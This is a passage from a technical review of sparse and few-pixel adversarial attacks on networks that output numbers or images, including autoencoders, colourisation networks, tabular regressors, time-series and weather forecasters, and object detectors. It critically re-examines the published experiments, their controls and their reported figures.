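Each group $g$ contributes almost 0 if its changes are far smaller than $\sigma$ and almost 1 if they are far larger, so for very small $\sigma$ the sum is close to the number of changed groups. For example, with three colour pixels as the groups and $\sigma=0.1$, a perturbation that changes two channels of one pixel by 0.3 and −0.4 scores 1.00, which matches the true count. Changing all nine values by 0.1 scores 2.33 instead of 3, and a smaller $\sigma$ would bring the score closer to 3.

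The groups may overlap, which makes the function useful for patches. A damaging region that straddles two fixed subsets counts as two, whereas overlapping windows let the optimisation select a connected region wherever it lies. Heshmati and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they attack only image classifiers, with the objective of making the network assign a wrong label. To use the method on a regressor, an attacker would have to replace that objective with the output shift. The weight on the sparsity term would then have to be chosen carefully, because only that term would keep the attack from adding pixels.

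## Experiments on autoencoders and colourisation networks

The Jacobian ranks pixels using a linear approximation of the network, and the real network may respond differently. Balda and colleagues therefore trained three networks that output images and attacked them with full access to the weights. They tried a few-pixel attack on only one, an autoencoder for small colour photographs. Changing one pixel did little damage to its output, but changing 100 chosen pixels did clearly more damage than changing 100 random ones.

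### The networks, the attacks and the random controls

Two of the networks are fully connected autoencoders, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. One reconstructs handwritten digits from MNIST, whose images are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, and the other reconstructs photographs from CIFAR-10. Balda and colleagues give their compression rates as 96% and 50%, respectively. If the rate means the share of numbers that the code drops, the digit autoencoder compresses 784 numbers into about 31, and the photograph autoencoder compresses 3,072 into 1,536. The third network adds colour to 96-by-96-pixel photographs from STL-10. Its architecture, designed by Baldassarre, González Morín and Rodés-Guirao, combines convolutional layers with an existing image classifier.

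The dense attacks either solve the Jacobian problem once or follow the gradient for 1, 10 or 20 rounds. The few-pixel attack also follows the gradient, but changes one whole pixel per round.

Each attack has a random control of the same size. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the control is Gaussian noise scaled to the permitted length. Under an amplitude limit, the control moves each input up or down by $\varepsilon$ with equal probability. For the few-pixel attack, it does the same to a random selection of pixels only. Because this last control randomises both positions and signs, a gap between attack and control doesn't show whether the attacker gained more from picking the right pixels or from moving them in the right direction.

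The measure of damage is the output PSNR, averaged over 20 randomly selected images.

| Network | Inputs changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 autoencoder | 1 pixel | Little damage |
| CIFAR-10 autoencoder | 100 pixels | Clearly more damage than 100 random pixels |
| MNIST autoencoder | All | The network removes random noise but not the chosen perturbation |
| STL-10 colourisation | All | Repeated linearisation lowers PSNR by more than 10 dB |

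### The few-pixel attack on CIFAR-10

Balda and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 autoencoder as robust to single-pixel attacks, but report that attacking 100 pixels reduces quality significantly compared with random noise. They plot both results as curves without giving decibel values. A hundred of 1,024 pixels is almost a tenth of the image, so the 100-pixel attack is only mildly sparse.

The published description also contains some slips. For the pixel attack, the text refers to the panel that the caption labels as a dense attack on MNIST. In another sentence, the random pixels are said to cause more distortion than "its random counterpart", but the first part of the comparison must be meant to refer to the chosen pixels.

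A more important discrepancy concerns the number of pixels. Balda and colleagues published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2019, and Balda presented the experiments again in a dissertation that year. In the dissertation, the legend of the few-pixel plot lists 1 and 10 pixels, but the text and the caption of the example images give 100. The averaged curves may therefore show the effect of changing 10 pixels, about 1% of the image, which would make the attack far sparser than the text implies.

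The plot's horizontal axis is also odd, because it is labelled as input PSNR in decibels but runs only from 0.1 to 0.7. An input PSNR of 0.7 dB would mean a mean squared error of 85% of the squared peak. That is close to the error from turning a black picture white, and no one-pixel attack can cause an error that large. The numbers make more sense as amplitude limits, from a tenth to seven-tenths of the full range. At the upper end, many changed pixels would fall outside the valid pixel range, and the attack has no constraint to prevent this. Modas and colleagues found that such invalid values greatly inflated the success of an attack on a classifier.

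Changing 100 pixels does more damage than changing one partly because the errors add up. Suppose that an autoencoder rebuilds clean photographs at 24 dB, the highest mark on the plot's output axis, and copies any change in an input pixel to the same output pixel. The attacker moves all three colour values of a pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new squared error adds to the old, changing one pixel lowers the PSNR to 23.5 dB, changing 10 lowers it to 20.6 dB, and changing 100 lowers it to 12.9 dB. The network would therefore look robust to a one-pixel attack and fragile to a 100-pixel attack, even though it doesn't amplify changes and no pixel is more vulnerable than another.

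The comparison with random pixels is better evidence, because changing 100 random pixels alters the image as much as changing 100 chosen ones. It shows that the attack exploits something about the network that random noise does not. But a one-pixel change could still cause a severe failure on one image while barely affecting the average over 20. If 19 images come out at 23 dB and one at 13 dB, the mean is 22.5 dB.

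### Why a single pixel may do so little

One plausible explanation is the narrow code, since a change lost in compression can't reach the output. In the simplest model, an autoencoder projects its input onto a subspace with as many dimensions as the code has numbers. A change to a single input value then keeps, on average over all input values, a share of its squared length equal to the size of the code divided by the number of input values. That share is 4% for the MNIST autoencoder and 50% for the CIFAR-10 autoencoder. Halving the squared shift reduces it by only 3 dB, so the explanation is much weaker for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. Balda and colleagues ran the few-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

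Averaging may matter more, because each unit in the first hidden layer adds up all 3,072 inputs, and a single input has little influence unless its weight is unusually large. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also tend to be similar, so training is unlikely to make the network rely heavily on any one of them. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists autoencoders among the defences that researchers have tried for classifiers. Such a defence depends on the autoencoder not reproducing the changed pixel.

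The experiments don't test these explanations. The attack may also have missed the worst pixel. With one round, it computes a single gradient, picks the pixel with the largest sum, and stops. The network is small enough to try every pixel at all eight corners of its colour box instead, which would take 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 runs per image, or about 164,000 for all 20 images. Balda and colleagues report no such check.

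Evidence from classifiers suggests that the choice of attack can make a large difference. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares few-pixel attacks on networks trained to resist them. One attack failed on 75% to 84% of the images, while a random search failed on only 35% to 61%. The paper proposes a hybrid that uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to add and drop, but accepts a change only if it improves the real loss. The hybrid follows the gradient's ranking only loosely when adding pixels, because the top of that ranking is unreliable on some robust networks. It follows the gradient more closely when dropping pixels, because the contribution of a pixel already in the perturbation is often easier to judge than the predicted gain from a new one. With the output shift as its loss, the same search would work on an autoencoder and would be a harder test than a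 single gradient step.

The one-pixel result contrasts with the success of Su and colleagues against CIFAR-10 classifiers, but they set no amplitude limit and ran a long search for each image. A label can also flip after a small change in the class scores, whereas PSNR averages the damage over 3,072 output values. Image size probably matters too, since their success rate was only 16% on ImageNet's larger photographs.

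### Dense attacks on digits and colours

The MNIST plots cover perturbations with an input PSNR of 10 to 40 dB. Under an amplitude limit, this corresponds to changing every pixel by 32% of the full range at 10 dB and 1% at 40 dB. In the example images, the digit autoencoder cleaned up random noise but not a perturbation from the one-step Jacobian attack. Repeating the gradient step strengthened the gradient attack, but the one-step Jacobian attack remained competitive with the repeated versions.

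If the autoencoder compresses each image to a code of 31 numbers, that would explain much of the gap between random and chosen noise. The Jacobian of such a network has a rank of at most 31, so at least 753 of the 784 independent input directions have no first-order effect on the output. Random noise spreads over all 784, so on average only 4% of its squared length falls within the 31 directions that matter. A dense attack can put the whole perturbation in those directions, but an attack on a single grey pixel cannot, because it can only raise or lower that pixel's value.

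Balda and colleagues write that their autoencoder results agree with those of Tabacof and colleagues, who found in 2016 that autoencoders were harder to attack than classifiers. The support is loose because the examples Balda and colleagues cite are cases in which the attack worked, and they measure damage to classifiers by the share of changed labels, which has no direct equivalent in decibels.

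The colourisation network was highly sensitive to 20 rounds of small changes to every pixel, even though the attacked image looked nearly identical to the original. Over the 20 test images, repeated linearisation lowered output PSNR by more than 10 dB. Because the attack changed every pixel, this result doesn't show that colourisation fails under a sparse attack.

The PSNR in the 10 dB dense result presumably compares the network's outputs before and after the attack, so it would measure the output shift rather than the error in the colours. The output axis of the plot reaches 40 dB, which means a typical difference of 1% of the full range, and a colourisation network is unlikely to match the true colours that closely.

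Some of the gain from repetition may also come from correcting a poor first step. When $f(x)$ is used in place of the unknown true colours, the first direction depends on the random offset, and later rounds turn the perturbation towards directions in which the network is more sensitive. This would help the attacker even if the network were linear, so not all of the 10 dB can count as evidence of curvature.

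Whether a few pixels could do similar damage depends on how the network's sensitivity is spread across the image. In a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels, changing 100 pixels by the full range gives a perturbation with the same $\ell_2$ length as changing every pixel by about 10%. The sparse perturbation produces about a tenth of the dense one's shift along the most damaging direction if that direction is spread evenly over all 9,216 pixels, but almost the full shift if it is concentrated on those 100 pixels. The classifier inside the colourisation network could make sparse attacks more effective, because it uses the whole image and a change in its output might alter colours far from the changed pixel.

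### Sparse attack vectors in colour estimation

*What does an Adversarial Color look like?* (2022) gives some evidence on how architecture affects that spread in a simpler task, where networks estimate the average colour of an image. The experiments vary the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), the dataset and the initial weights, and compare the perturbations that the attack produces, called attack vectors.

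Fully connected networks generally had sparser attack vectors than convolutional ones. Training with stochastic gradient descent made the vectors less sparse in both architectures. The convolutional networks were more robust, and their attack vectors were more consistent across datasets.

Average colour is a convenient test because the ideal Jacobian is known. In an image of 1,024 pixels, each pixel should contribute 1/1,024 of the average, so turning one pixel from black to white should move the estimate by about 0.001. A sparse attack vector therefore suggests that the network gives some pixels far too much weight. This can easily happen in a fully connected network, which learns a separate weight for every pixel, whereas a convolutional network applies the same filters across the image. That would explain the difference between the two, though the optimiser also has an effect.

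The correct output also changes with the input in this task. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 raises the true average by 0.1, so the network's output should rise by the same amount. An attack's effect should therefore be measured as the change in the output minus the change in the true average.

The study's assessment is qualitative, and sparsity here describes the perturbation an attack produced, not a limit on the attacker. One perturbation can be sparser than another and still change hundreds of pixels, so the result is compatible with the CIFAR-10 autoencoder, also a fully connected network, being robust to a single changed pixel.

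### Later attacks on networks that output images

Leaving aside depth and optical-flow networks, a limited search found no few-pixel attacks from 2025 or 2026 on image reconstruction, restoration, super-resolution or learned compression. It also found no sparse follow-up to the colourisation experiment, but no query targeted colourisation specifically, so such a follow-up may well exist.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (2022) describes two dense white-box attacks on networks that sharpen blurred photographs. One maximises the reconstruction error, and the other pushes the output towards an image of the attacker's choice. Both limit the amplitude of the perturbation but not the number of changed pixels. Ideally, according to the paper, the distance between two outputs never exceeds a constant times the distance between their inputs. If the $\ell_2$ norm measures both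 distances, this condition sets the same bound for sparse and dense perturbations of equal norm. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, turning one black pixel white has the same $\ell_2$ norm as changing every value by about 3% of the full range.

Attacks on super-resolution networks, which produce a larger and sharper version of an image, have received less attention. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025) notes that no one had studied them thoroughly and cites only preliminary work by Choi and colleagues. Their attack maximises the total degradation of the output image, which depends on the output's resolution. This is a problem for networks that can enlarge the same input by different factors, because the totals are not directly comparable.

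Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks published between 2017 and February 2026, but they selected work on tasks such as classification, recognition and segmentation (assigning a class to each pixel), so the absence of image-output regressors from their review is weak evidence that nobody has attacked one. Where those studies report PSNR, it generally measures how closely the altered input matches the original, so the attacker wants a high value. In the autoencoder and colourisation experiments, the attacker wants a low PSNR at the output.

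## Experiments on tabular models and forecasters

Changing one pixel had little effect on the CIFAR-10 autoencoder, partly because a pixel is a tiny part of an image. A table record may have only a dozen fields, and a forecaster may use only ten series. Each input then influences the prediction more, and a single false value can shift it noticeably.

### Four datasets and three kinds of noise

Gupta and colleagues tested their Jacobian attack on four prediction tasks: the hourly output of a power plant, the quality score of red wines, the age of abalone (a shellfish) and the arrival time of flights. The first three datasets are public and have 1,599 to 9,568 records. The flight data come from industry and include about 740,000 test records. The networks are fully connected with a single output. Every input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard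 deviation.

Each attack has three random controls, which use Gaussian, uniform or binary (plus or minus) noise scaled to the same norm as the attack. The table gives results for the $\ell_2$ attack at a budget of 0.1. This attack is dense and serves as a baseline for the sparse one.

| Predicted quantity | Inputs | Mean error, no attack | Mean error, attacked | Output shift, random noise | Output shift, attacked |
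|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power output | 4 | 0.0064 | 0.0103 | 0.0013–0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.12 |
| Abalone age | 8 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flight arrival | 14 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0026–0.0027 | 0.0118 |

The power and flight figures are so small that they must be on a rescaled output, and therefore don't convert directly to megawatts or minutes.

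In all four tasks, the error after the attack is almost exactly the original error plus the shift (for abalone, 1.68 + 0.72 = 2.40), because the attacker knows the correct answer and picks the sign that moves the prediction away from it. If every flight prediction were off by 0.0092 and the attack shifted each one by 0.0118 in a random direction, half of the errors would grow to 0.0210 and half would shrink to 0.0026. The mean error would then be 0.0118, a rise of 28%, compared with 127% in the experiment. For an attacker who doesn't know the correct answer, the shift is the more informative number.

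Gupta and colleagues also report a relative measure of how much the error grew, but they average it only over the records where the error grew. This makes random noise look more damaging than it is. In one test on the flight data, random noise left the mean error at 0.0092 but scored 0.20 to 0.22 on this measure, which has a maximum of 2.

### One false entry in a flight record

The $\ell_1$ attack is the sparse one. By construction, it puts its whole budget on the input with the largest derivative. (This holds only if the weighting matrix ignores correlations between inputs, and Gupta and colleagues don't specify which matrix they used in the tests.)

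At a budget of 0.1, the attack moved one of the 14 fields by a tenth of its standard deviation and doubled the mean error, from 0.0092 to 0.0185. The output shift was 0.0095, compared with 0.0007 to 0.0008 for random noise. At a budget of 0.2, the mean error rose to 0.0281 and the output shift to 0.020.

| Norm of the limit | Error at 0.1 | Error at 0.2 | Shift at 0.1 | Shift at 0.1, binary noise |
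|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.0185 | 0.0281 | 0.0095 | 0.0007 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.0209 | 0.0325 | 0.0118 | 0.0027 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0311 | 0.0525 | 0.0220 | 0.0099 |

The sparse attack does the least damage in this table, but the comparison is uneven because a budget of 0.1 allows very different amounts of change in each norm. An attacker who changed all 14 fields equally could move each by only 0.007 under the $\ell_1$ limit, by 0.027 under the $\ell_2$ limit, and by 0.1 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, where the total change would be 1.4. Every perturbation that satisfies the $\ell_1$ limit also satisfies the other two, so an attacker who solved each problem exactly would do at least as much damage under $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ as under $\ell_1$.

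The binary noise moves every field by the same amount, up or down at random, so its $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions differ only in size. The $\ell_\infty$ version shifts the output 3.7 times as far as the $\ell_2$ version and about 14 times as far as the $\ell_1$ version. These factors match the $\sqrt{14}$ and 14 expected from the change of norm alone with 14 inputs.

Taken together, the three attacks also indicate how the network's sensitivity is spread over the fields. For a single output, the linear theory gives

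$$\text{shift}_{\ell_1}=\varepsilon\max_i|J_i|,\qquad \text{shift}_{\ell_2}=\varepsilon\|J\|_2,\qquad \text{shift}_{\ell_\infty}=\varepsilon\|J\|_1$$

The most influential field therefore accounts for about 43% of the summed sensitivity of all 14 fields (0.0095 out of 0.0220), and changing it alone produces 81% of the $\ell_2$ attack's shift. These percentages are approximate because they are ratios of averages over many flights. But the linear theory seems adequate here, since doubling the budget roughly doubled all three shifts.

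The random controls are a weak baseline for the sparse attack because they spread the small $\ell_1$ budget over every field. A fairer control would move one randomly chosen field by 0.1. Gupta and colleagues didn't run this, but the linear theory gives its expected shift as the $\ell_\infty$ attack's shift divided by 14, or about 0.0016. Compared with this control, the field chosen by the sparse attack matters about six times as much as an average one, rather than the 11 to 13 times that the published controls suggest.

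The paper doesn't name the chosen field. It could be an initial estimate of the same arrival time, which the network is supposed to refine. A network that does this well should respond strongly to the initial estimate, so this sensitivity would not necessarily be a flaw.

### The "few inputs" test and the wine result

Gupta and colleagues ran another test that they describe as attacking few inputs, but the attack could change most of the fields: 3 of 4 for the power plant, 8 of 11 for wine, 7 of 8 for abalone and 10 of 14 for flights. For abalone and flights, they excluded only the categorical fields. They chose the fields in advance, and the attack spread an $\ell_2$ budget over all the chosen fields. The shift stayed at 0.012 for flights and 0.36 for abalone, and fell from 0.0040 to 0.0034 for the power plant. This suggests that the categorical fields add little to an attack, but it doesn't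 show that attacking a few fields is enough.

On the wine data, attacking all 11 fields shifted the predicted score by 0.12, less than the 0.13 shift from attacking only 8. This seems impossible at first, because an attacker with access to all 11 fields can leave three of them alone, so the best attack on 11 can't be weaker than the best attack on 8. The same happened at a budget of 0.2, with shifts of 0.21 for 11 fields and 0.22 for 8.

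The likely explanation is that neither attack is optimal, because both maximise the shift of the linearised network. Suppose a network has derivatives of 3 and 4 with respect to two inputs, but the second input stops having any effect after it moves by 0.02. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the linearised attack moves the inputs by 0.06 and 0.08, for a predicted shift of 0.50, but the real shift is only 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. An attacker restricted to the first input would move it by the full 0.1 and get a shift of 0.30. The wine network seems to be the least linear of the four, since doubling its budget raised the shift by only about 75%.

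The choice of sign may also contribute, because it depends on the true score, while the reported shift is measured from the network's original prediction. In a nonlinear network, the two signs can produce shifts of different sizes, and the attack may pick the smaller one. Rounding also matters, because values reported as 0.12 and 0.13 could be as close as 0.1249 and 0.1251.

### A winery and a Bayesian network

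*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), a later paper, also uses wine as an example, this time to attack Bayesian models. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so it returns a distribution of predictions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a winery reports 11 measured indicators to a rating agency and falsifies them to make a bottle seem more valuable. With the true indicators, the expected profit is about 1.4 in the paper's units, and the winery wants the agency's model to give 3.

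The expected value averages over all possible weights and quality scores, so the attacker usually can't compute its gradient exactly. The attack instead estimates the gradient from random samples, takes a small step, brings the perturbation back within its limit if necessary, and repeats. The attack reached the target with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

For one wine, Arce and colleagues compare an $\ell_1$ limit and an $\ell_2$ limit, both at 0.3. The $\ell_2$ attack changed all 11 indicators. The $\ell_1$ attack changed six, and two of those accounted for 86% of the budget. Its effective support, the measure that Shirian and colleagues use, is 2.4 indicators. As with the flights, the budgets are only nominally equal, because the $\ell_2$ attack's changes add up to 0.77. The comparison covers only the changes to the indicators, not the resulting shifts in value, so it doesn't show how much damage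 the attacker gave up for sparsity.

The linear theory predicts that the attack changes one indicator, but it changed six. Four of the six changes are 0.017 or smaller and may be left over from a noisy search. The network is also nonlinear, and the attacker aims for a set value instead of the largest possible shift.

### Moving a forecast through other series

When a forecaster follows several related series, an attacker may be able to change the forecast for one by altering only the others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) attack models this way in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. To distort the forecast of one customer's electricity use, for example, the attacker falsifies the past readings of a few other customers. Their motivating example is a share price, which someone might influence by trading in other companies' shares.

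The perturbation $\eta$ has one row per series. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\eta}\ \big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat z\mid x+\eta]-t\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta^{\text{target}}=0,\quad \#\{i:\eta^i\neq0\}\le k,\quad \|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat z$ is the forecast under attack and $t$ is the value the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues try setting $t$ to half and to twice the model's original forecast, and report the result with the larger error.

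These limits allow large perturbations. The main model takes ten series with 96 past values each (120 in one dataset), so changing one series changes a tenth of all inputs. Changing nine changes 90%, which is not sparse. The amplitude limit $\varepsilon$ is half of the largest past observation. As written, that maximum is taken over all ten series, so if a customer's peak use is a tenth of the largest customer's, an attack could alter one of their readings by five times their own peak.

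Liu and colleagues have two methods for choosing which series to change. The deterministic method works as follows:

1. Optimise a dense perturbation of all series by gradient descent, clipping every value to the amplitude limit.
2. For each series other than the target, add up the absolute changes.
3. Keep the $k$ series with the largest totals and set all other changes to zero, including those to the target.

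This ranks the series by how much the attack changed them, which may differ from how much they affect the forecast. The method also doesn't re-optimise the remaining changes after the cut, even though they were computed to work alongside the removed ones, including direct changes to the target series. As with masks and amplitude caps, the attacker would probably do better by including the restriction in the optimisation from the start.

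The probabilistic method learns which series to change. Each series $i$ has a probability of being altered,

$$r_i=\frac{k}{\sqrt d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j}}$$

where $d$ is the number of series and the $\gamma_i$ are learned weights. If a random draw selects the series, its changes come from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance are also learned. Otherwise the series stays as it is. The whole procedure is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the selection and the changes together.

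The selection probabilities add up to at most $k$, which limits the average number of changed series but not the number changed in a single draw. With ten series, equal weights and $k=5$, each of the nine available series has a 50% chance of selection, and about a quarter of draws change more than five. The published algorithm also states an amplitude limit but has no step that enforces it, and Gaussian samples can be arbitrarily large. The probabilistic attack may therefore have been less constrained than the deterministic one.

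### How much the forecasts changed

The tests use DeepVAR, a model that forecasts a probability distribution, on four datasets: hourly electricity use, hourly occupancy of car lanes in San Francisco, half-hourly taxi rides in New York and daily views of Wikipedia pages. Liu and colleagues measure error by the weighted quantile loss, which compares nine quantiles of the forecast distribution with the true value and divides the result by the size of the true value. If the forecast were a single number, this loss would be the absolute error as a fraction of the true value.

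| Dataset | Method | No attack | 1 series | 5 series | 9 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deterministic | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Electricity | Probabilistic | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Traffic | Deterministic | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Traffic | Probabilistic | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Taxi | Deterministic | 1.21 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.56 |
| Taxi | Probabilistic | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.91 | 2.48 |
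| Wikipedia | Deterministic | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia | Probabilistic | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

(The traffic attack has two target series, so only eight others were available even at the nominal limit of nine.)

On the electricity data, falsifying one other customer's history raised the loss by 20% with the deterministic attack and by 50% with the probabilistic one. Falsifying five customers' histories raised it by 102% and 214%, respectively. The deterministic attack raised the average forecast's error from 40% of the true value to 49% with one customer and 75% with five.

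Traffic is the exception, because the deterministic attack slightly lowered the error when it perturbed one series or three. Pushing a wrong forecast toward a multiple of its original value can bring it closer to the truth, and the crude selection step may also have removed the changes that mattered. When Liu and colleagues targeted one lane at the first forecast hour instead of two lanes at the last two hours, the loss rose steadily with the number of perturbed series, though perturbing the first raised it by only 6%.

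They conclude that the probabilistic method is generally stronger. It was stronger on all four datasets when one series was changed, but with five or more, the deterministic method did more damage on both traffic and taxi data. The spreads are also wide. On electricity data, the loss was 0.29 ± 0.17 before the deterministic attack and 0.34 ± 0.21 with one series changed. The attack may still have raised the error consistently on each forecast, but these two figures can't establish that.

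The main comparisons have no random control, even though single values can move by half of the largest observation and random changes that large might also do damage. Liu and colleagues partly address this with a further test, in which they took the series that the deterministic attack had selected and altered it with an attack designed for DeepAR, which forecasts each series separately. This raised DeepVAR's loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while the attack designed for DeepVAR raised it to 0.390. About a third of the damage therefore came from disturbing that series at all, and the rest came from choosing changes that would affect the target.

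Informer, a model that forecasts single values instead of distributions, was also attacked on the traffic data. Changing one series barely raised its mean squared error, from 0.0552 to 0.0554. Changing three nearly doubled it, and changing five raised it sixfold. An indirect attack can therefore need to change several series to have much effect.

### Weather and energy

Weather models receive far more data than any of these forecasters, from many organisations that an attacker might infiltrate. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attack Google's GenCast. This model turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps, guided by the two latest states of the atmosphere. They report that altering less than 0.1% of the measurements could create false forecasts of extreme wind, rain or heat at chosen places. They also changed the predicted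 path of Hurricane Katrina to miss New Orleans.

For comparison, nearly a hundred satellites supply about 90% of the data, so one satellite supplies a little under 1% on average. The 0.1% is not an $\ell_0$ limit, because the attacker's optimisation problem restricts the mean and standard deviation of the changes to each variable, not how many grid values change. Imgrund and colleagues allow changes all over the globe because a polar-orbiting satellite passes over each grid point about twice a day. This is closer to a dense attack with small amplitudes. A false storm warning also differs from a measured shift, because it depends on whether the forecast passes a threshold.

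In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attack the weather model FourCastNet by changing only selected variables, a selected region, or both, with penalties for extreme values and abrupt transitions. By changing only the temperature input, they moved a 24-hour temperature forecast towards the conditions for 120 hours ahead. They also reshaped forecasts over South America by changing temperatures only there. Each variable has 1,038,240 values on FourCastNet's global grid, so an attack that is sparse in variables can still change about a million numbers. Restricting the attack to a region makes it a patch, which was plainly visible without the penalty for abrupt transitions.

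*FABLE* (2025), a different attack on weather models, instead defines a localised attack by the places where the forecast should change. This definition doesn't by itself limit how many inputs the attacker alters.

In energy forecasting, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) tests an attack that changes 40% of the input time steps, a large share for a sparse attack. The mean absolute error after the attack was 0.403, slightly less than when the attack changed every step. The attacker had to change each step more to get a similar effect from fewer steps, so the paper's detector missed slightly fewer of the sparse attacks. For road traffic, a limited search found no attack from 2025 or 2026 that alters only a few observations, so the San Francisco results from 2022 remain the closest evidence.

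### Altered values that contradict the rest of the data

A sparse attack changes some values but not related ones, so it can produce inconsistent data. For example, if an attack changes the distance in a flight record but not the coordinates of the two airports, anyone who recalculates the distance from the coordinates will find the discrepancy. Gupta and colleagues limit the size of the change but don't check for such inconsistencies.

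The winery example has a similar problem. In the printed values, the $\ell_1$ attack changes the fourth indicator from 0.006 to −0.075. The indicators appear to be scaled from 0 to 1, in which case no wine in the data has a negative value. If they are in the dataset's usual order, the two largest changes lower the residual sugar and raise the density, even though dissolved sugar makes wine denser.

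A general limit on similarity doesn't necessarily help. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* argues that an unrestricted adversary produces implausible data, such as an owner's claim that a house 4 km from the station is next door to it. The study therefore requires a minimum cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the original and altered records as vectors but not their lengths. For a record with four fields, all equal to 0.5, doubling every field leaves the cosine similarity at 1, while doubling only one lowers it to 0.945. At a threshold of 0.95, which gave the best results in the study, the adversary could double all four fields but not just one.

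*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that attacks on forecasters usually compute a new perturbation for each input window. This includes AAIM, a sparse method that keeps changes only at the most important time steps. Because the windows overlap, a reading appears in 96 successive forecasts when each window holds 96 hourly values. Separate attacks could require that reading to have a different value each time, even though someone who tampers with a meter can normally record only one false value per hour.

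Arif and colleagues' penalties keep the weather fields smooth and within a plausible range, but don't ensure that an altered temperature agrees with the unaltered pressure and wind. Imgrund and colleagues did test detection and found detection rates below 3.1% even under ideal conditions. However, their attacker alters the model's input grid directly. Real observations first pass through data assimilation, which combines them with other measurements and a short-range forecast, so an attacker who controlled one satellite would have to find raw readings that produced the desired grid.

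### Access to the gradients

All of these attacks use gradients, and whether an attacker could obtain them depends on the application. Imgrund and colleagues consider full access to weather models plausible because the leading ones are generally open source. An airline's arrival-time network or a rating agency's wine model would more likely be private.

Arce and colleagues tested the dense $\ell_2$ attack, with a budget of 0.5, when the winery lacks full knowledge. Not knowing the network's architecture made almost no difference. With only a third of the training data, the attack missed its target of 3 by 0.73, and with only the seven most predictive indicators it missed by 0.43. With only the seven least predictive, it missed by 1.36, hardly better than the 1.6 miss from honest reporting. In a separate test on a simple linear model, an attacker with different data and different prior assumptions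 never raised the model's uncertainty, however large the perturbation.

The DeepAR test supports the same conclusion for forecasts, since changes designed for the wrong model did only a third of the damage. When a record has few fields, though, an attacker may not need gradients. They could find the most damaging of 14 fields by raising and lowering each one in turn and comparing the 28 resulting predictions with the original.

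## White-box attacks on object detectors under a pixel limit

Attacks on object detectors under a pixel limit provide indirect evidence about regression, because they have mostly tried to make the detector stop reporting objects. A detector predicts coordinates for each box and also decides which boxes to report, so an attack can remove a box from the output while barely changing its predicted coordinates. An attack on a forecaster succeeds by shifting the predicted number itself.

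### From candidate boxes to reported boxes

In the notation of *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), a detector turns an image into a list of boxes,

$$b_i=(p_i^x,\ p_i^y,\ w_i,\ h_i)$$

where the first two numbers locate the top left corner and the other two are the width and height. Each box comes with a probability for every object class and for "background". Some detectors, including YOLOv4, also give each box a confidence that it contains any object at all.

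YOLOv4, a one-stage detector, predicts boxes and class probabilities in a single pass. Faster R-CNN has two stages. It first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its coordinates again (*RPATTACK*, 2021).

Both designs produce far more boxes than there are objects, so two clean-up steps follow. The detector discards every box whose score is below a threshold. Then non-maximum suppression looks for boxes that overlap heavily and keeps only the one with the highest score. (DETR, a newer detector built on the transformer architecture, does without suppression.)

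The confidence threshold acts as a decision boundary. If it is 0.5 and a pedestrian's box has a confidence of 0.55, an attack that lowers the confidence to 0.45 deletes the box, even if its coordinates move by less than a pixel.

Suppression can also make a box appear to move. Suppose a detector produces two candidate boxes for a bus, both 100 pixels wide, with the second 15 pixels to the right of the first. Their scores are 0.90 and 0.85, so the detector reports the first. If an attack lowers the first score to 0.80, the detector reports the second, and the reported box shifts by 15 pixels although neither candidate has moved. A change in the reported coordinates therefore doesn't prove that the attack shifted the regression outputs.

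Intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of how well two boxes agree, is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Sliding a box sideways by a third of its width gives an IoU of 0.5 with the original. Shrinking its width and height by 29% around the same centre also gives 0.5, so IoU alone doesn't distinguish an error in position from an error in size.

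### The 2020 detection challenge

In 2020 Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a contest to attack object detectors, as part of the CIKM conference. According to *DetDak* (2020), the code repository of the entry that came seventh out of 1,701, entrants added patches to photographs of objects from 20 classes so that four detectors would miss the objects. Entrants knew that two of the detectors were YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, but the organisers kept the other two secret.

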